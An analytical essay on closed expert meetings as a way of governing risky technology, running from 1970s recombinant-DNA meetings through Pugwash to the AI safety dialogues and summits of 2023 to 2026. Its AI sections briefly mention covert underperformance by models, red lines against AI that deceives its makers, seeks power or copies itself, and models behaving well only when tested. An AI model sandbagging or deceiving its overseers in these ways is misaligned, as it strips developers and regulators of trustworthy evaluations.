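Kennedy said in 1977 that the evidence had changed, and much of the change came from closed meetings of specialists. The NIH brought together experts on gut bacteria in Bethesda, Maryland, on 31 August 1976. A larger group met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and American and European virologists met at Ascot, near London, in January 1978. The specialists at Bethesda and Falmouth considered whether K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become a dangerous germ. Those at Ascot considered what might happen if K-12 carried viral genes. Each group concluded that the hazard was very small.

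Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, made the main case against these meetings. In her view, the dispute over genetic engineering ended because powerful interests prevailed, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) lists those interests as governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public.

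Some of her best evidence comes from the Bethesda transcript. One participant told the others that they were dealing with molecular politics, not molecular biology, and that they had to consider both because so much science was at stake. Another advised concentrating on epidemics because that was what people feared, and said a convincing argument about them would make much of the public trouble go away.

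Wright argues that this changed the question. In 1975 people had worried about many hazards, including infections among laboratory workers and the transfer of genes from K-12 to hardier gut bacteria, both of which could happen even if K-12 could never start an epidemic. The specialists chose to concentrate on whether K-12 itself could cause an epidemic, the question on which they could be most reassuring.

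The answer then reached the public in a simplified form. On 14 July 1977 Sherwood Gorbach, who had chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Ten days later the *New York Times* printed a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All". The full proceedings did not appear until 1978, so for months legislators had the summary without the papers behind it. Some participants complained to the NIH that they had reached no such agreement about the transfer of genes to wild strains.

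The reply to Wright is that the specialists were right about K-12. After half a century in laboratories, the strain had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in a human gut, and volunteers who swallowed it soon stopped carrying it. At Falmouth, researchers reported that adding genes from dysentery-causing bacteria to K-12 had not made it dangerous. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that live K-12 carrying a mouse tumour virus's DNA in a plasmid had infected none of the mice they fed or injected with it. Nothing since has overturned the main conclusion.

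The virologists at Ascot reached their conclusion before the mouse results, one of the most direct tests of it, were available. They reasoned from what they knew about viruses and bacteria, which was reasonable for experts, but their wish to get back to work could have influenced their judgment. That wish may also have affected the scientists Sullivan described, who first raised the alarm and then changed their minds.

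I think Wright is right about how people used these meetings, but she goes too far if she means that they manufactured the conclusion. The participants' interest in a reassuring answer is a reason to check the evidence, and the evidence on epidemics holds up. But Gorbach's letter addressed one question about one strain, and people in Washington treated it as an answer to a much larger one. The bills would have covered every organism that anyone might alter. A more careful response would have been to exempt K-12 and pass the rest. The House bill would have allowed this, since it let the secretary exempt any work that posed no significant risk.

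### The AI panel of 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up the panel on long-term AI while he was president of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. Its members worked in three groups before meeting at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. One group considered the pace of AI and whether people might lose control of it. Another considered nearer-term disruptions, such as criminals using AI. The third considered legal and ethical problems, including who is liable when a machine makes a bad decision.

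The guests were distinguished, and almost all were AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng of Stanford, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning. None of the people then best known for arguing that advanced AI might escape human control attended. Those absent included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had published an influential paper on the subject the year before.

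In the interim report that August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, described scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complicated systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that people could study how likely it was. It was odd, then, that the group also recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

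The panel did not do much to reassure the public. The *New York Times* had already covered it in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Officials may have paid more attention to this type of expert opinion. After the panel, Horvitz founded a long-term study, whose first report, in 2016, called attempts to regulate AI in general misguided and favoured separate rules for separate industries. That October, a White House report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Neither conclusion can be traced to the panel's weekend meeting in 2009, and the White House had many other advisers.

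The innocent explanation is strong here. In 2009 computers were still bad at recognising ordinary objects in photographs, and the breakthrough came three years later. The researchers on the panel knew how often their field had disappointed people. A sensible expert could easily have looked at the systems of the time and concluded that the public was worrying about the wrong things.

The panel's judgement about a runaway explosion looks much worse in late 2026. No such explosion has happened, but AI is now helping to build its successors at the leading companies. The panel's scepticism about loss of control has held up better, since there has been no large-scale loss of control. But smaller failures, such as OpenAI's trouble with covert underperformance, are still worrying.

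The members gave no dates or probabilities, so their forecast cannot be scored exactly. They were right if they meant that an intelligence explosion was unlikely within ten years, but probably wrong if they meant that it need not concern anyone planning for the next twenty. A reader in 2009 could not tell which they meant, though anyone deciding whether to start a research programme needed to know.

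There was no AI law for the panel to block, so the main harm from any false reassurance was probably a delay in safety research. Verifying the behaviour of complex systems was a good research subject in 2009, and the panel recommended it, but large grants for AI safety did not come until 2015. A more worried panel might have brought them sooner, or it might have been ignored, as people who were more worried than the panel mostly were.

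### Promising to keep talking

One version of the statement drafted in 1977 for the Berg letter's signatories ended by proposing a panel of scientists, officials and distinguished members of the public. The panel would study the problem in depth, away from television lights and political abuse, then recommend what to do. Meanwhile, Congress would pass no legislation, and companies would remain free to ignore the Guidelines.

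The House bill of 1978 would also have set up a commission to study genetic manipulation much more broadly than the Guidelines did. But everyone would have had to follow the NIH's safety rules while the commission worked. Towards the end of the two years, Congress would have reviewed the evidence and decided whether a permanent law was needed. Both proposals promised further discussion, but they differed in what people could do in the meantime.

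Whether work pauses during the talks is a fairer test of a meeting than whether it ended in a call for more talk, since nearly all of them do, often for good reason. Berg's committee proposed another meeting in 1974, but its pause gave the people who wanted to carry on a reason to hurry. They have little reason to do so when work continues during the talks. The gene-editing summits are closer to the 1974 arrangement because their answer has remained "not yet" while the discussion continues. The AI panel of 2009 asked for more study with no limit in the meantime, though nobody could then have said which experiments to stop.

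A conference's call for more discussion can fail to prevent a stricter rule. The organisers of the 2010 Asilomar climate conference ended it with a statement calling for more research and wider public discussion. The ETC Group, which had opposed the conference from the start, wanted a moratorium and took its case to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty. Seven months after the conference, governments meeting in Nagoya, Japan, agreed that, apart from small controlled studies, no climate engineering that might affect biodiversity should go ahead until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States, where the conference met, never joined the treaty, but the limit was firmer than anything the participants at Asilomar had agreed on.

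## Meetings between rival states and rival companies

The governments that met in Nagoya had no power over the United States. Rival states have no funder or regulator above them that can turn a meeting's text into a requirement, as the NIH did in 1975. Rival companies in different countries are in much the same position, since nobody regulates both OpenAI in San Francisco and Alibaba in Hangzhou. Such states and companies can be brought to adopt a private meeting's norm only if the guests persuade their own governments or employers.

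Guests who can do this may form an epistemic community, the kind of network that Belfield saw at Puerto Rico. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, says that members of such a community must share values, beliefs, standards for judging evidence and policy aims. This excludes a lobby whose members disagree about the facts, and a group of chemists who want nothing from the government. Haas argues that officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may need experts to tell them what their own country's interests are. This is useful between rivals because each side only has to conclude that some policy would be bad for itself, without becoming more generous or trusting.

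Experts don't always have this effect, and the literature is a poor guide to how often they do. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

### Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They included Americans, Soviets and a physicist from China. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier, and Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist with a summer home in the village, paid for the meeting. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy at the time, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study written largely for philanthropists. The conferences have continued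 since.

Guests came as individuals and usually met without publicity. Few people had heard of Pugwash before it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). This privacy let a Soviet physicist discuss an idea that his government had not approved. It also makes the conferences' influence hard to study, according to Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019).

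The guests were less independent than the rule implied. China's government kept political control of its delegation. Some Americans stayed in close touch with the White House, partly because Soviet guests took them more seriously if they did. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to hold separate Pugwash talks with Soviet scientists. Even so, American critics called Pugwash a communist front, and Soviet hard-liners said it served Western imperialism.

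Some dependence on governments was unavoidable, because a guest whom no official would listen to could speak freely but could not change anything. However, a guest close to his government might simply be repeating its position. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, thought the meetings' value came from guests who could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for arms control.

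### The 1963 test ban

In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower followed some months later. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of negotiations between rivals, describes how doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing hindered the talks on a permanent ban.

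Verification was partly a scientific problem, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. At a private Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", in both countries. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December.

The two governments then also failed to agree on how many inspections to allow. They got around this in 1963 by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, so the black boxes were not needed. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, the main book on these networks, accepts political scientist Matthew Evangelista's argument in it that scientists influenced Khrushchev's approach to the ban. The black boxes are good evidence that Khrushchev was listening to them.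 But the public was also frightened of radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had just given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. Pugwash probably helped keep the negotiations going, but it is hard to credit it with the treaty.

### Limits on missile defence

The case for Pugwash is stronger on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists came to believe that such defences would make war more likely, although in the early 1960s many people thought it obvious that a country should defend itself.

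An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side attacks first, 800 of its missiles get through, and if each destroys one enemy missile on the ground, the victim has 200 left, all of which the attacker's defence can stop. In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to shoot first. In calmer times, each could cancel out the other's defence by building 200 more missiles, so the defences would also speed up the arms race.

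In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits the idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community, which developed it at home before it spread to the Soviet Union. Around 1960, for instance, a seminar at Harvard and MIT included the economist Thomas Schelling and the future secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Rani similarly finds no sign that the argument against missile defence originated at Pugwash. The Americans arrived with it and tried to convince the Soviets.

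The talks seem to have convinced at least one important person, the head of the Soviet delegation. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal talks. Two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to those talks. Much of the persuasion took place in smaller meetings outside the main conferences, among people who knew each other through Pugwash.

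Soviet scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, and to other leaders, but there is little direct evidence of what the scientists told them. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument when President Johnson's defence secretary put it to him. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

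Evangelista thinks the scientists' advice was decisive because none of the leaders' other reasons was strong enough. Rani considers it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already concluded that the defences would not work. In that case they could have accepted the limits because they wanted an arms-control success and were giving up nothing useful. If one is 90% sure that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, 80% sure that the scientists passed the argument on, and 50% sure that the leaders needed to hear it, the chance that the meetings made the difference is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, which is still high for a set of conferences.

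### Did governments listen only when it suited them?

Sceptics can point out that both governments had their own reasons for these treaties. By 1972 neither superpower had a clear nuclear advantage, and the arms race was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. Even according to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers consider the peace networks' influence negligible.

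In a 1972 report that Evangelista found in a Moscow archive, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the missile-defence treaty. This is the most favourable official evidence, but it should be discounted somewhat because he was writing to justify continued support from his government and had good reason to make the conferences sound useful. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) also lists wars and human-rights disputes that could hinder cooperation however well the scientists got on.

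The scientists could not make a government want an agreement, as the sceptics say. But a leader who wants one still has to decide what to agree to, and the scientists had a detailed proposal that people on both sides understood. Rani calls this a window of opportunity.

The Soviet physicist Evgenii Velikhov became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that Gorbachev meant the halt to last until the end of the year but extended it through 1986, although the United States kept testing. In 1986 American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

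Soviet scientists lost influence as their country became freer. Evangelista (1995) found in *The paradox of state strength* that after 1989 they could promote their policies more openly but had less success getting them carried out. A scientist who can reach a dictator may need to persuade only him, but in a more open system scientists have to compete with generals, companies and legislators, as American scientists always had.

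Other critics think Pugwash asked for too little. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, one speaker argues that arms control made nuclear weapons more acceptable because people believed they could be "controlled a bit". Japanese participants in the 1960s wanted to abolish the weapons, while the Americans and Soviets took nuclear deterrence as their starting point. This helped the American and Soviet scientists reach an agreement that their governments might accept, but it meant setting aside the Japanese goal of abolition.

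### Chinese and Western AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a deliberate attempt at something similar. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* opens its account of the third meeting with the manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Participants in the second meeting made the comparison too, writing in their statement that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* quotes the statement.

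Unlike most Pugwash guests, the AI scientists publish a signed statement after each meeting.

| Place | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Register the most capable models; spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Prohibit systems that cross certain "red lines" |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | International agreements to prepare for AI emergencies |
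| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Make developers show that their systems are safe; agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Work together to prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The Beijing meeting had the best access to people in power. *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed the statement. They wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That account comes from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the meeting, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

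In Venice, the participants turned to enforcing the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a plan for national safety authorities to meet, agree on how developers should register and disclose their models, and prepare for emergencies. The plan would have provided a way to check compliance with the red lines, roughly as local committees did for the NIH Guidelines, but governments have not adopted it.

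By April 2026 AI had crossed the red line on cyberattacks. The London signatories wrote that some leading systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level abilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full statement. The signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other essential services. They also wanted defenders to get new models first, and they called for a "legal compact" that would require tests, and sometimes delays, before wider release. They did not repeat the call to prohibit AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Such a ban would have required companies to withdraw products they were already selling.

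The London text is more practical than the Beijing one, and an official could act on it immediately. But it is also evidence that the earlier norm failed. The companies building the most capable systems went past the limit, and many of the people who set it are now asking who should be allowed to use systems that exceed it.

### Bletchley Park

The British government held an invitation-only summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited ministers, company heads, researchers and a few campaigners. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They published it on the first day because diplomats had already agreed on the wording. The discussions at Bletchley therefore could not have shaped its contents, though the invitation gave the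 governments a reason to negotiate it.

The same is true of the testing institutes that people often credit to the summit. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, before the summit began, and built it out of a government taskforce that had existed for months. The United States announced its own institute on the summit's first day, two days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The summit probably hastened both announcements by giving officials a deadline and an audience, but that is different from changing people's minds.

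On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test the most powerful models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Rival companies might hesitate to show each other an unreleased model, but each can show its own to a government. The institutes therefore partly solved the problem of having no authority above the parties, but only within friendly countries, and they could not stop a release.

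The summit also led to a regular scientific report, which Bengio chairs. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The report is the result most like the work of an epistemic community, because it gives officials in rival countries a common account of what AI can do and where the evidence is weak. It is also one of the easier results to credit to Bletchley, because the governments commissioned it there.

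### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, remained focused on safety, with greater demands on the companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish rules for handling severe risks before the next summit. Each would set its own limit for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. Longterm Wiki's *Computer Weekly*, a summary of press coverage, reports that 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work out red lines for unacceptable risks.

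Anthropic had published a policy of this type in September 2023, before Bletchley, so the idea did not come from the summits. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI published documents in the days around the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline for the promise made in Seoul. That timing is good evidence that Seoul spread the practice to companies that might otherwise have taken longer, even if some have kept the details of their promises as unevenly as they kept the White House commitments. China Daily reported that 17 Chinese companies had also made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance in China.

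In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, something the summits could not do. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements. The Seoul promises were only one contributor to these requirements, alongside company policies and expert advice.

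In Paris the hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment, jobs and access to the technology. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that it did too little to address national security and governance. Within days Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, and both continued to test models.

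India named the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as economic growth, skills and access to computing power. These priorities were reasonable for a country with few leading AI companies and hundreds of millions of poor people, but they left much less time for the risks that the Bletchley summit had been held to discuss.

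The safety agenda seems to have shrunk because governments wanted something else, not because guest lists grew longer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers of an international meeting in the summer of 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. A private meeting of scientists has little power over what governments want.

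### Research that rivals can share

Two months after Paris, Singapore's government invited more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The meeting's premise was that rivals can share some safety research without losing much. If a Chinese laboratory learns an American method for detecting when a model behaves well only because it is being tested, its models become easier to check but no more capable. Both sides benefit, so they can share such methods without much trust.

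The experts sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. At a second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, they added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. They also drew up ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed in a personal capacity.

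The agreement is impressive given who took part, but it requires very little sacrifice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that it is "not a policy document". It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. A company can endorse every research priority and still release a model too early. The meetings produced the shared list, but there is little evidence so far that funders or companies have changed their plans because of it.

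All four founders of the International Dialogues sit on the Singapore steering committee, as does Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio also chairs the international report. This network closely fits Haas's definition, because its members share an account of the danger and meet repeatedly, and several advise their governments. Since largely the same people take part each time, the three similar documents do not represent independent opinions.

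### Washington and Beijing

The most valuable outcome of such meetings would be an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had been discussing military AI in private for years and may have helped with the wording. But neither government had to give anything up, because neither wanted to let AI make that decision.

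When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, two years after the previous ones. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recommends that the talks begin with the misuse of AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The London scientists had chosen the same subjects a month before Trump's visit. Nobody has shown that their statement influenced either president, and both governments could see the danger of cyberattacks for themselves.

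Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience will apply straightforwardly to China. Chinese and American experts have many more ways to meet than their Cold War predecessors did, so any one closed meeting is less unusual. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four other private meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

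If the official talks do make progress, the scientists' earlier discussions will have saved the negotiators some time. Xiao is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua research centre that published the Chinese version of her article. In that version, she writes that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions at the International Dialogues and elsewhere. She thinks the main obstacle is political, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks begin.
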